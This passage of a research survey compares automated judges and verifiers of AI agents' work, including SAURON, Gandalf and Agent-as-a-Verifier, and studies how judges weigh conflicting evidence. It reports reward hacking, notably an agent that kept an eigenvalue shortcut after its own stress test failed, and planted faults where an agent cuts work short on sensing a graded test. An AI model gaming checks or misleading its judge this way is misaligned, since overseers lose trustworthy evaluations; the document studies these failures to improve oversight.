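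Some of the apparent false positives are probably errors in the programs. Cui and colleagues had two annotators review the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that OSWorld's programs had marked as failures, and both judged 34 of them successful, about 9% of all 361 attempts. In one, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed, and the program rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because that spelling wasn't on its list. VAGEN agreed with the programs 83.1% of the time and with the human labels 92.9% of the time. If the programs were wrong as often in VeriCUA's training run, such errors could account for about two-thirds of the 13.6%, which would still leave false positives in about 4% of attempts.

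A policy can benefit from such errors without trying to deceive the Judge. In the spending-report example, suppose that four of eight attempts include the scanned invoice and four skip it, but the final screenshots look equally good. If the Judge accepts all eight based on those screenshots, every advantage is zero and training does not favour including the scan. Now suppose that opening the scan visibly crashes one of the four attempts that use it. The crashed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. In total, the four attempts that use the scan receive −1.5 and the four that skip it receive +1.5, so training favours skipping the invoice.

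Wang and colleagues tested for this only indirectly. The trained Judge's lead over the untrained one in agreement was 4.2 points in the first half of policy training and 3.2 in the second. The policy also solved more tasks according to the programs, so it can't have learned mainly to look successful. But a lead over another judge of the same design doesn't show whether accepted failures became more common. Since the researchers had a program's verdict for every attempt, they could plot how the share of accepted attempts that had failed changed during training. Where no such program exists, using the Probe on a random sample of accepted attempts would give a similar warning.

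### Agents that recognise useless evidence and carry on

Agreement is also little help in explaining why a judge stops. It may have found what it needed or run out of rounds. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these explanations in agents that answer questions with a search tool. In some runs they made the tool return paragraphs about unrelated questions, and recorded whether the agent considered each result useful.

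The researchers recorded some agents' opinions of a failing tool's results, and those agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on 1 of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when forced to answer at that point.

To test what stopping depends on, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step with different histories:

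$$\Delta = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated has a positive $\Delta$, and one that stops based only on how many actions it has taken has a $\Delta$ of zero. For four open-weight models without help, $\Delta$ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. Telling the smaller models that they had eight actions made them answer, but mostly on the eighth, and with sixteen actions they answered on the sixteenth. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt only partly worked.

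Taking the decision away from the agent did work. When the surrounding program let the agent do nothing but answer after five useless results in a row, average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The right number depends on the tool, and Zhang and colleagues tuned it for a tool that either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. They studied agents rather than judges, and a judge whose checks find nothing should leave the matter unresolved because it can't safely answer from memory.

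VeriCUA's rewards discourage that. After the Judge uses the Probe, the penalty is 0.3 for a wrong verdict and 1.0 for an unresolved one, so a Judge that has found nothing always scores better by guessing. Unresolved verdicts during policy training fell from 1.9% with the prompted Judge to 0.4% with the trained one. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could partly reflect more guessing.

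### Trained and untrained stopping judges

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the stopping decision by itself. Their agent searches the scientific literature for evidence about a claim, such as whether one protein activates another, and records the relevant facts in a file. A separate judge scores whether the evidence is sufficient, from 0 to 1. The agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds, then gives its verdict. The researchers changed only the judge, testing each one on the same 200 claims, 40 from each of five databases.

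The trained judge is a tiny neural network that takes as input ten numbers summarising the evidence, such as how closely the papers match the claim and whether they support it. It was trained on a different dataset. With this judge, the agent's verdicts matched the databases on 77% of claims, compared with 65% when the agent was prompted to use all four rounds. When a prompted model judged sufficiency instead, the match rate was about 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 73% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 68% with Qwen3.5-9B. A random score gave 70%, so Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest prompted judge, was no better than chance at deciding when to stop.

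Over all five databases, the trained judge leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by about four points, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to be meaningful. Ai and colleagues emphasise that it beat Haiku on three of the databases, but those are the three where it did best. As with VeriCUA, the better-supported finding is that a small trained judge can match a large prompted one.

The prompted judges in this study tended to stop too early. They stopped after fewer rounds than the trained judge on every database, and their scores were overconfident on one database that the researchers examined more closely. The agents in the search experiment, by contrast, tended to stop too late. The material each group received may explain the difference, because a few papers on the right topic can look like sufficient evidence, whereas unrelated paragraphs can lead an agent to search again. A developer who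 tests a judge's stopping decision with only one kind of material could therefore correct the wrong fault.

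## A judge whose evidence is verified before it counts: SAURON

A judge can choose a good check, run it properly and still base its verdict on something the check didn't return. When Brown and colleagues gave judges a false expert opinion, some judges invented support for it. SAURON, which Sanayei and colleagues built at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, adds a step to prevent this. The judge must state each finding as a claim and cite its source. SAURON then compares the claim with the source, and only claims that match can support a verdict.

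### From a criterion to a verdict

In the paper's main example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but its trace contains 51 events. The rubric has 30 criteria, which need different kinds of evidence. The final state is enough to tell whether the stored savings goal is $20,000. The judge needs both the state and the trace to tell whether the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. Only the trace shows whether the agent consulted the user's Chase bank account before reporting the total.

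SAURON first uses a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to group criteria that probably need the same evidence, with up to 12 in each group. The model also writes a short summary of the task with suggestions about where to look. The judge can use the summary for guidance but can't cite it.

An investigator, the main judging model, then works on each group. Its prompt contains neither the trace nor the final state, so it has to query them. Broad queries locate relevant entries, and targeted ones retrieve a single value or a few neighbouring events. No reply can exceed 24,000 characters. In the example, the investigator finds the $20,000 savings goal. It then reads an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data recorded in the trace. The Chase criterion needs the same account data, so the investigator only has to find the event where the agent reported the total and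 confirm that the lookup came first.

The investigator submits each finding in the form

$$a = (x, t, \ell)$$

where $x$ is the claim, $t$ one of 12 types of evidence and $\ell$ the location of the source. For the savings goal, $x$ is that the goal is $20,000, $t$ is a value in the state, and $\ell$ is the path to that value. SAURON retrieves the content at $\ell$ again instead of relying on the investigator's account of it. If the claim is exact, ordinary code compares it with the stored value. Other claims need interpretation, such as whether a passage blames one-off Amazon purchases for February's overspending. These go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the result. In the example, SAURON rejects a claim that the agent emailed the report, because it can't retrieve the cited source. The investigator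 receives the reason for each rejection and can revise the claim.

When the investigator proposes a verdict, a finalizer checks that the verified claims it cites are relevant and sufficient. The two different Amazon totals support a verdict of unmet. If a criterion contains a word such as "every" or "none", the evidence has to cover the whole set, and for larger sets another model call checks this. A claim that something never happened also needs proof. SAURON can go through all the recorded calls to confirm that the agent never called a particular tool, but a keyword search that finds nothing isn't proof. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists its claims and their locations, so a person can trace it back to the evidence.

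The investigator decides when to stop, within a budget of up to 60 turns per group. If it uses up the budget, it gets one last turn to decide the remaining criteria from the claims it has already verified. SAURON marks any criterion still undecided as unmet and records that the evidence was missing.

This procedure mainly guards against errors in reading and weighing evidence. It does less to guard against a poor choice of checks, because a claim can be true and still miss the problem. If a criterion vaguely required an accurate report, the investigator might cite the verified fact that the report contains an Amazon total of $1,147 and never compare that total with the account data.

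### Gandalf, the strongest rival

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Gandalf, the judge that came closest to SAURON. Gandalf is an agent with a command line and a file editor, and it runs inside a copy of the environment where the agent it grades worked. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and what code to run, and stops when it reaches a verdict. It reports the evidence behind each verdict, but no separate step compares that evidence with its source.

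Dücker and colleagues' own test set contains 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers labelled each criterion and agreed on 92.1%. As in the SAURON paper, an unmet criterion is the positive class. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored an F1 of 0.892. Archipelago, which converts the changed files to text and grades each criterion in a single call, scored 0.765 with the same model and cost three times as much.

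Gandalf's accuracy seems to come mostly from its freedom to open files and run code. Adding extra tools for financial data and instructions about banking conventions made no measurable difference to its F1. RewardKit, a separately developed judge with the same freedom, scored within 0.012 of Gandalf on each of four models. Gandalf's score fell only slightly when it judged more criteria at once, from 0.880 with 16 per session to 0.858 with 64. Some judges in RuVerBench lost more than 30 points of balanced accuracy with four or five criteria per call, perhaps because they had no tools to recheck the evidence.

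Judges with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors, which matters when their verdicts are used for training. Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol. With Gemini 3 Flash, it accepted about 115 criteria that the work failed and rejected about 111 that it met. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it wrongly accepted only about 22 but wrongly rejected about 266. A policy trained on GPT-6.1-Sol's verdicts would receive undeserved credit about a fifth as often but miss deserved credit more than twice as often. Dücker and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error, though they didn't train a policy to measure the effect of either.

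### SAURON on human-labelled criteria

Sanayei and colleagues took 100 episodes from an internal collection of 700, in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant with simulated personal data. Human annotators labelled the 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON scored an F1 of 0.96 and Gandalf 0.92. SAURON also cost 23% less ($298 against $388 for the whole set), because it retrieved only the parts of the record it needed. SAURON's F1 was higher than Gandalf's with all eight underlying models, by 0.01 to 0.05.

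SAURON could read the trace and Gandalf couldn't, so the two judges differed in their evidence as well as their method. SAURON's lead over Gandalf, averaged across the eight models, was 0.07 on the 411 criteria about how the agent worked and 0.01 on the 2,175 criteria about the outcome. Most of the outcome criteria don't require the trace, so SAURON's method has only a small advantage where both judges can reach the evidence.

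AutoRubric's score depended even more on what the judge could see. AutoRubric has no tools, and in the SAURON paper it scored 0.65 from the agent's response alone. When Dücker and colleagues tested it on their own personal-assistant tasks, it read the whole trace and scored 0.934, close to Gandalf's 0.955. The tasks and models differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a low score for AutoRubric in one paper is a poor guide to how it performs with better evidence.

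### Planted faults

People may miss faults when they label the criteria they are given. To get cases with a known answer, Sanayei and colleagues edited recorded episodes to make 637 pairs, each with one version that contains a fault and one that doesn't. The faults fall into 13 families of 49 pairs each. In some families, the researchers removed a successful tool call from the trace or added a claim that the agent had done something it never did. In others, they changed a value in the final state but left the agent's report of it unchanged. The judge assesses each version against one criterion.

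The overall score is the detection rate $D_f$ minus the false-alarm rate $F_f$, averaged over the families:

$$\Delta_{\text{fault}} = \frac{1}{13} \sum_{f=1}^{13} (D_f - F_f)$$

The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agent-as-a-Judge here refers to a specific earlier system that follows a fixed sequence of steps.

| Judge | Evidence besides the response | Faults detected | False alarms | Score |
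|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| AutoRubric, with trace | Trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, with trace | State and trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | State | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| AutoRubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

Many of the faults are visible only in the trace, so judges without it scored low, as expected. Comparing SAURON with the judges that received the full trace is more useful. Those judges did worst when the trace and the state disagreed. In one such family, the state contains a different value from the one the agent reported. SAURON scored 0.90 on it, Gandalf with the trace −0.27 and AutoRubric with the trace −0.94. In another, a tool reports that it saved a value but the value isn't in the state. There, SAURON scored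 1.00, Gandalf with the trace −0.10 and AutoRubric with the trace −0.20.

AutoRubric can't detect these conflicts because it isn't given the state. The edit changes only the state, so AutoRubric receives the same material for both versions. If it gave both the same verdict, it would be right about one and wrong about the other, and it would score about zero. Its actual score was −0.94, which means that nearly every answer counted as an error. Sanayei and colleagues count missing and undecided verdicts as errors on both versions, so AutoRubric probably left nearly all its verdicts undecided, which is sensible for a judge without access to the state.

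Gandalf could have compared the trace with the state, and Sanayei and colleagues conclude that it missed the conflicts because it didn't. Its running time fits this explanation. Gandalf took 140 seconds per version without the trace and 66 with it, so the trace seems to have replaced some of its inspection of the files. Setia and colleagues' judge likewise made about half as many tool calls when it had the trace as well as the state. A judge that accepts a trace's record of a successful save has no reason to open the file. To counter this, SAURON's prompt tells the investigator to treat the state as the truth and the trace as a source of leads. The investigator must also cite both sides to report a conflict.

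The test is easier than real judging because each criterion describes the behaviour that the edit may have changed. The 97% therefore measures how well SAURON finds and reads evidence for a suspected fault, and a judge without that description would probably catch fewer faults. The faults also resemble SAURON's types of evidence, which include whether a call took place, the order of two events and whether the trace and state disagree. Even so, SAURON scored only 0.69 when the researchers moved a tool call after the agent's final reply, whereas AutoRubric with the trace scored 1.00.

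Several families imitate reward hacking, but the researchers wrote these examples themselves. In one, the agent states that it cut the work short because the run looked like a graded test. A policy that had learned to deceive its judge would probably not leave such a statement in the trace.

### Real errors in other agents' traces

*TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, provides a test with real errors that were labeled outside the SAURON team. It contains 148 traces with 841 annotated errors, such as poor planning or misuse of a tool. The traces come from a group of agents that answers research questions and from a single coding agent, whose traces are much longer (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). The final states aren't available, so SAURON can't compare them with the traces.

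Sanayei and colleagues turned each of the 21 error categories into a criterion stating that the trace contains no such error. On the research traces, SAURON with GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 0.53 for detecting which categories were present, against 0.46 for both Gandalf and the benchmark's own judge. It found 73% of the annotated error locations, compared with 55% for the better of the other two. It gave both the right location and the right category for 44% of errors, compared with 25%.

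The location scores probably make SAURON look somewhat better than it is. They measure only how many annotated errors a judge finds, with no penalty for wrong locations, and SAURON reports every location that its verified claims cite for an error. The F1 score does penalise false reports of a category, and SAURON's lead on that score is smaller. SAURON also cost about twice as much as its rivals, because ruling out a type of error can mean reading the whole trace. On the coding traces, it got both the location and the category right for only 10% of the errors, compared with 6% for the best rival. Validation can stop a judge from reporting an error that its source doesn't support, but the judge still has to find the errors.

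### Finding evidence and validating it

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of SAURON one at a time to see how much each contributes. They used 860 decisions, 506 from the human-labelled set and 354 from the planted faults. The complete judge scored 0.96.

| Change to SAURON | Change in F1 | Cost relative to full version |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace in the prompt instead of queries | +0.01 | 3.03 |
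| No comparison of claims with sources | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| No model check of interpretive claims | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No comparison by code | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Access to the trace matters five times as much as validation in this test. The mix of cases exaggerates the difference, though, because planted faults make up 41% of the decisions and the judge can't see many of them without the trace. Losing the trace would probably matter less in ordinary personal-assistant work, where only about one criterion in six concerns the process.

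At this level, a fall of 0.03 means roughly 80% more errors. Even without validation, SAURON's investigator still has to give a source that exists, and the finalizer still checks whether the claims support the verdict. The 0.03 therefore measures only the benefit of checking that each claim matches its source. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the interpretive claims, because code and the separate model call are about equally good at checking exact ones.

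SAURON did slightly better with the whole trace in its prompt, at three times the cost, so a long trace doesn't in itself prevent a judge from noticing conflicts. This makes it more likely that Gandalf missed the conflicts in the planted-fault test because it didn't compare the trace with the state. SAURON's short queries therefore save money but don't improve accuracy.

The agent in these episodes wasn't learning from SAURON's verdicts. Validation might be worth more than 0.03 against a policy that had learned to make misleading claims, but such a policy could also mislead the model checking the claims. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover this, and leave using SAURON as a training reward to future work. A separate study at Scale AI trained policies against rubric judges, but not against SAURON.

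### Disagreements about wording

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. Sanayei and colleagues read all 65 and concluded that 62 were about how to read the criterion and three were about the evidence. In two of those three, SAURON ran out of budget, and in the other it missed a violation.

In 34 cases, SAURON applied the wording more literally than the annotators did. One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave May 22 without the year, so SAURON marked the criterion unmet, but the annotators accepted the date. In another 14 cases, SAURON applied a prohibition too broadly and counted harmless actions as violations. It was more lenient than the annotators in six cases. For example, one criterion required the report to state debt payments of $2,040, and SAURON accepted a report that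 listed separate payments of $1,470 and $570.

Most of the 65 errors would therefore count against the agent. The usual error counts don't show this, because a criterion that describes bad behaviour is "met" when the agent misbehaves. Of the 21 criteria that SAURON marked as met and the annotators marked as unmet, 14 are prohibitions that SAURON read too broadly, so these errors penalise the agent rather than give it undeserved credit. By this count, only about eight of the 65 disagreements favoured the agent. A strict judge is safer for training than a lenient one, although a policy might learn to copy details of the rubric's phrasing that a user wouldn't care about, such as the year in a date.

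Better evidence won't resolve these disagreements. The two annotators initially disagreed on about 5% of the criteria, or roughly 130, twice the number on which SAURON differed from the final labels. On this data, clearer criteria would probably improve the verdicts more than further checks on the evidence would. This may not be true elsewhere, since all the episodes come from one agent and one kind of work.

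Budget limits caused few problems here, but marking undecided criteria as unmet could matter more in training. SAURON labels these cases, though, so developers could leave them out of the reward.

### Certificates for an agent's claims

SAURON checks the investigator's claims about the evidence. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system designed to choose the best of several attempts at a task. It starts with what the agent claims to have achieved and derives the checks that would prove it. For each attempt, it produces a certificate that records the claims, the checks they need and the results.

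Six roles, all played by a language model, share the work. An extractor breaks the attempt into claims and notes which claims depend on others. A compiler lists the conditions $\varphi_o$ that would together establish each claim $c$:

$$\bigwedge_{o \in \mathcal{O}(c)} \varphi_o \Rightarrow c$$

where $\mathcal{O}(c)$ is the set of required checks. A critic then attacks the list by looking for a situation that satisfies every condition although the claim is false, or one where the claim is true but a condition fails. If the house-fund checks only required the report to contain an Amazon total, the critic could point out that the total might omit some purchases. This addresses check selection directly, which SAURON's validation doesn't. The remaining roles propose a way to carry out each check, run it and review the result.

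For the claim that the whole task is done, the compiler derives the conditions from the task and information about the files as they were before the agent started. It doesn't see the agent's account or finished work, so the agent can't replace the task with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. Each condition also specifies whether the record of the agent's actions is enough or the check has to examine the delivered files. The record can never settle a condition that concerns the files. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict, and an outcome supported only by the record counts as unverified.

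Sun and colleagues tested SAURON on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks. The choice of attempt mattered on the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. SAURON's certificates led to a passing attempt on 30 of these. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores the recorded attempts without opening the files, chose a passing attempt on 24 with the same underlying model and on about 28 in its best published configuration.

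The scoring may favour the certificates. A task counted as a success if any top-ranked attempt passed, even if a failing attempt tied with it. Certificates probably produce more ties than numerical scores do, because they sort attempts into only a few levels, such as "verified" and "refuted".

Agents also solved more tasks when they could submit claims while working and were shown any counterexamples. The number solved rose from 8 to 11 out of 12 on a sample of FrontierMath problems, from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, and from 37 to 45 out of 50 on CyberGym, a security benchmark. On one maths problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by only about $10^{-15}$, too little for a numerical test to detect, and the verifier refuted it by analysis. Runs with this feedback took about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work if it tried to finish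 without a certificate. The extra time may account for some of the improvement, because the researchers didn't give the unaided agent as much computation.

### A program that passed the benchmark's tests

The clearest case of a certificate catching work that a benchmark had accepted comes from a Terminal-Bench task. The agent had to write a program that finds the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a small matrix $A$ and a matching vector $v$, such that $Av = \lambda v$ within a tolerance, and runs faster than a standard library. For a 2×2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the agent used the shortcut $v = (b, \lambda - a)$, which is correct in exact arithmetic.

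Agent-as-a-Verifier tested 4,083 matrices and found one where the shortcut fails. Its $a$ is about $-5.4 \times 10^{23}$, and $\lambda$ differs from $a$ by less than 1. A computer can store numbers of that size only in steps of about 67 million, so it calculated $\lambda - a$ as zero. The second entries of $Av$ and $\lambda v$, which should be equal, were then 0.53 and 0. The program still received full marks because the benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, with no such extreme values, and its speed test did not check the answers.

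Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the trace supports that description. One of the agent's own stress tests reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix, and the agent kept the shortcut anyway. Without the trace, the shortcut could look like an ordinary programming error, since few matrices contain entries that differ by a factor of $10^{24}$. This single case doesn't show how often certificates catch such solutions. On two other tasks, the system refuted the only attempt that passed. One of those attempts had imported a standard Python module that the task didn't mention.

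### Evidence that the agent produced

The certificates also marked some failed work as verified. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth. The verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, confirmed the answer by comparing it with the agent's own ranking, which was wrong. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, the system no longer certified the answer as fully verified. In a database-recovery task, however, both models accepted the agent's answer after comparing it with the database that the agent had repaired.

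SAURON has the same weakness, since its validation establishes only that a claim matches its source. If the assistant in the house-fund example saved an incomplete copy of the account data and based its report on that copy, a claim that the two totals agree would pass. To catch the error, the investigator would have to check the bank tool's original output. Sun and colleagues' rule about examining the delivered files doesn't solve this either, because the agent wrote those files. A judge also needs to identify who produced each source, and where possible it should compare the work with a source that the policy couldn't have changed.

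## How models weigh evidence that conflicts

Knowing who produced a source helps a judge only if the judge gives that source the right weight. When evidence conflicts, the judge has to decide which evidence to believe. The most controlled test of this step uses language models as forecasters rather than as judges. Studies of judges have found related tendencies, along with many errors that look like bad weighing but happen because the judge never had the evidence it needed.

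### Recency, stated reliability and forecasts

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models two sources that disagreed about a risk score. Real data seldom reveal which source deserved trust, so the researchers generated their own. The score lies between 0 and 1 and drifts from minute to minute:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s + \epsilon_t$$

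where $x_t$ is the score at minute $t$, $s$ a constant slope and $\epsilon_t$ random noise. The model gets 16 readings, or a summary in words that contains none of the readings, and predicts whether the next value will be above or below 0.5. To create a conflict between text and numbers, the researchers generate a second series with the opposite outcome and summarise that one instead. They ran 2,000 cases in each of four settings.

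| Setting | How the two sources differ | Which one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One is text and the other is numbers | Text and numbers in turn |
| Recency | They cover different periods, with timestamps | The newer one |
| Reliability | One has half its readings missing, or a note that its data were partly corrupted | The intact one |
| Forecast | One is a tool's prediction for the minute in question | The observations |

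Every model was very accurate when it had only the correct source, so most mistakes when sources conflicted came from relying on the wrong one. In the baseline setting, the four Qwen3 models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) relied more on numbers, while Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B relied more on text. Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. Some of the larger Qwen3 models did worse than guessing in several conditions where the text was right. Nearly all the models also gave more weight to whichever source came last in the prompt.

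Timestamps largely overcame these preferences, and most models chose the newer source. Accuracy fell further in the reliability setting, and Carletti and colleagues conclude that models follow recency more consistently than stated reliability. The forecasts reduced accuracy the most. When the observations came first and the false forecast last, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero. The forecasts affected Llama and Mistral much less. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

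The comparison between recency and reliability isn't quite fair. In the recency setting, both sources can be right about their own period, since a score that was high at 14:09 can be low at 14:33. In the reliability setting, the sources describe the same period, so one must be wrong, but missing readings don't make the remaining ones false. In one example, the remaining readings are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, while the intact summary describes a high and concerning level. The benchmark counts the summary as right, though a sensible person might well believe the readings.

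The models' trust in the forecasts is harder to defend. The last readings are far from 0.5, and crossing it within a minute would take a much larger move than the usual change between readings. The models may rely on the forecast because it gives a value for exactly the minute in question, so they only have to compare one number with 0.5.

None of these models was acting as a judge. They had to choose between A and B without tools, written reasoning or the option to leave the question undecided. Changing the letters or order of the answers shifted Qwen3-4B's accuracy on conflicting evidence by 20 percentage points on average, but by only about one point when the model had a single source. Little can therefore be inferred about judges from the exact error rates.

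The types of conflict carry over better to judges. A judge has to weigh recency when an early trace entry differs from the final state, and reliability when the agent's account differs from a tool's output. An outside opinion about the verdict resembles the forecast because both supply a ready-made answer. Judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment often deferred to such opinions, so small forecasting models aren't the only ones that defer too much to ready-made answers.

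### Correct values that judges reject

Judges also make mistakes when nothing in their input states the answer. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check a single value in a tool call, such as the vehicle ID that an agent passes to a car-rental service. In one case, the search result containing the correct ID was 8,560 characters long, but the judges received only the first 1,000, as often happens when developers shorten the record to save space. All four judges tested on this case rejected the correct ID.

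Ma and colleagues call any text that states what the value should be a reference. They group correct values by origin and compare how often a judge accepts each group:

$$\text{Gap}(p) = A(\text{visible}) - A(p)$$

$A(p)$ is the share of correct values from origin $p$ that the judge accepts, and "visible" means the value appears in the part of the conversation or tool record that the judge can read. The researchers call the difference the derivation gap. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values, because judges use the scoring scale differently. The table gives the range across seven judges: two models built only for scoring and five general models of up to 27 billion parameters.

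| Origin of the correct value | Test set | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tool result or request, missing from the shortened input | ComplexFuncBench | 56–81 |
| Default value in the function's documentation, which the judge can read | FC-RewardBench | 14–51 |
| No matching text anywhere, so the judge has to infer it | FinTrace | 23–32 |

The first gap comes mainly from evidence that the judges never saw. It shrank by 38 to 63 points when three of the judges received the full history. The second gap comes from how the judges weighed the evidence, because they could see the default. Default values were correct about as often as visible ones (77% against 75%), so there was no statistical reason to distrust them. The third gap may be partly justified, since only 45% of the values with no matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones.

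To study hidden evidence more closely, Ma and colleagues built FCRB-Relocate from 257 correct values. They moved each value from the user's request into a list of eight entries returned by an earlier tool call. The request now identified the right entry by an attribute unique to it. In one version the right entry came second, where the judge could read it. In the other it came last, in the part of the list that was cut off from the judge's view. A wrong entry came first in both versions.

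Four judges ranked correct values above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.919 to 0.999 when they could see the right entry. When it was hidden, the AUROC fell to between 0.398 and 0.490, and to between 0.267 and 0.399 when correct values were compared only with the visible wrong value. Missing information would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but these judges ranked the visible wrong value above correct ones more often than not. A careful judge could have ruled out the visible entry because it lacked the attribute the user asked for, so the judges also gave that entry too much weight.

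A second controlled set, FinTrace-HC, pairs two wrong values for the same argument, one that occurs earlier in the history and one that doesn't. Three of the four judges gave the value from the history a higher score, by 4 to 8 points out of 100 on average. In a more direct test, the researchers took 59 wrong values from ComplexFuncBench and added excerpts from the history around each place where the value occurred. The excerpts showed that the value existed but not that it was right. Three judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2. A tool-using judge that searches a trace for the value it is checking collects this same kind of evidence.

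Qwen3.8-27B resisted these excerpts, but its gap on default values was 36 points, compared with 14 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B, which had largely resisted the false forecasts, had the widest gap in all three rows of the table. The two experiments measure different errors, so a model that does well in one may do poorly in the other. Neither experiment included the largest commercial models.

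### What a judge needs in order to find an error

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work for a company called Hosho, kept the judge and its instructions fixed and changed the material it received. They drew their predictions from a theory of control systems, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set beforehand, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

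In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't give the cost. A judge that read only the reply flagged no errors in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it identified one that gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, models were much more accurate when they could see the document. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, not much better than chance. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Opus 4.8 is more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash and costs 10 to 17 times as much, but it scored lower without the document than Flash did with it.

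Whether the source helps a judge find an error depends on where the evidence for that error is. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by whether the evidence was in the output or outside it. The source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. Much of the drop came from translations out of English, perhaps because the source text drew the judge's attention away from faults in the translation's wording. The pattern is weaker without those translations.

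When the researchers gave the judge a tool for detecting contradictions within an answer, the share of human-marked errors it found dropped from 65% to 30%, because the answers contradicted their sources rather than themselves. With passages from an unrelated question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. It apparently treated whatever document it received as the standard for the answer. These figures depend on a small model that matches the judge's complaints to the human-marked errors, and under a stricter matching rule the right source no longer increased the number of errors found.

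### When a reference answer displaces the source

Many evaluation datasets include a reference answer, which is easy to give to a judge. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the reference answer can replace the source or add to it. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy.

| Task | Neither | Source only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 | 0.552 | 0.618 |
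| Questions with one correct answer | 0.645 | 0.852 | 0.919 | 0.903 |

When a judge checked news summaries against the original article, also giving it a correct reference summary removed most of the article's benefit. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences as wrong when it had only the article, but 70% when it had both. The article contained all the evidence it needed, but it gave too much weight to the reference. Good summaries can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported even though the article confirmed them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, but they didn't test this explanation.

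The reference helped the judge on questions with one correct answer, partly because a correct response to such a question mostly repeats the reference. Without the source, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers to these questions when it saw both the question and the answer, but 20% when it saw only the answer. Seeing the question may have led the judge to form its own answer and reject any that didn't match, although the two prompts were also worded differently.

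In another study, a judge marked facts as invented because the reference lacked them. *NEIGHBOR* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an assistant that uses documents and account records to answer residents' questions about local services in a large East Asian city. One domain expert and a judge, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 350 answers from seven systems on a scale of 1 to 10. The judge's overall scores averaged 0.19 points above the expert's for the three systems without tools and 1.28 points below for the four with tools. The gap was widest on avoiding invented facts, where the judge scored the tool-based answers 2.29 points lower than the expert did.

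For example, three versions of the assistant answered a question with the same fee rates, while the reference answer mentioned only that a separate policy sets them. The expert scored each version 8 for avoiding invented facts, and the judge scored them 2 or 3.

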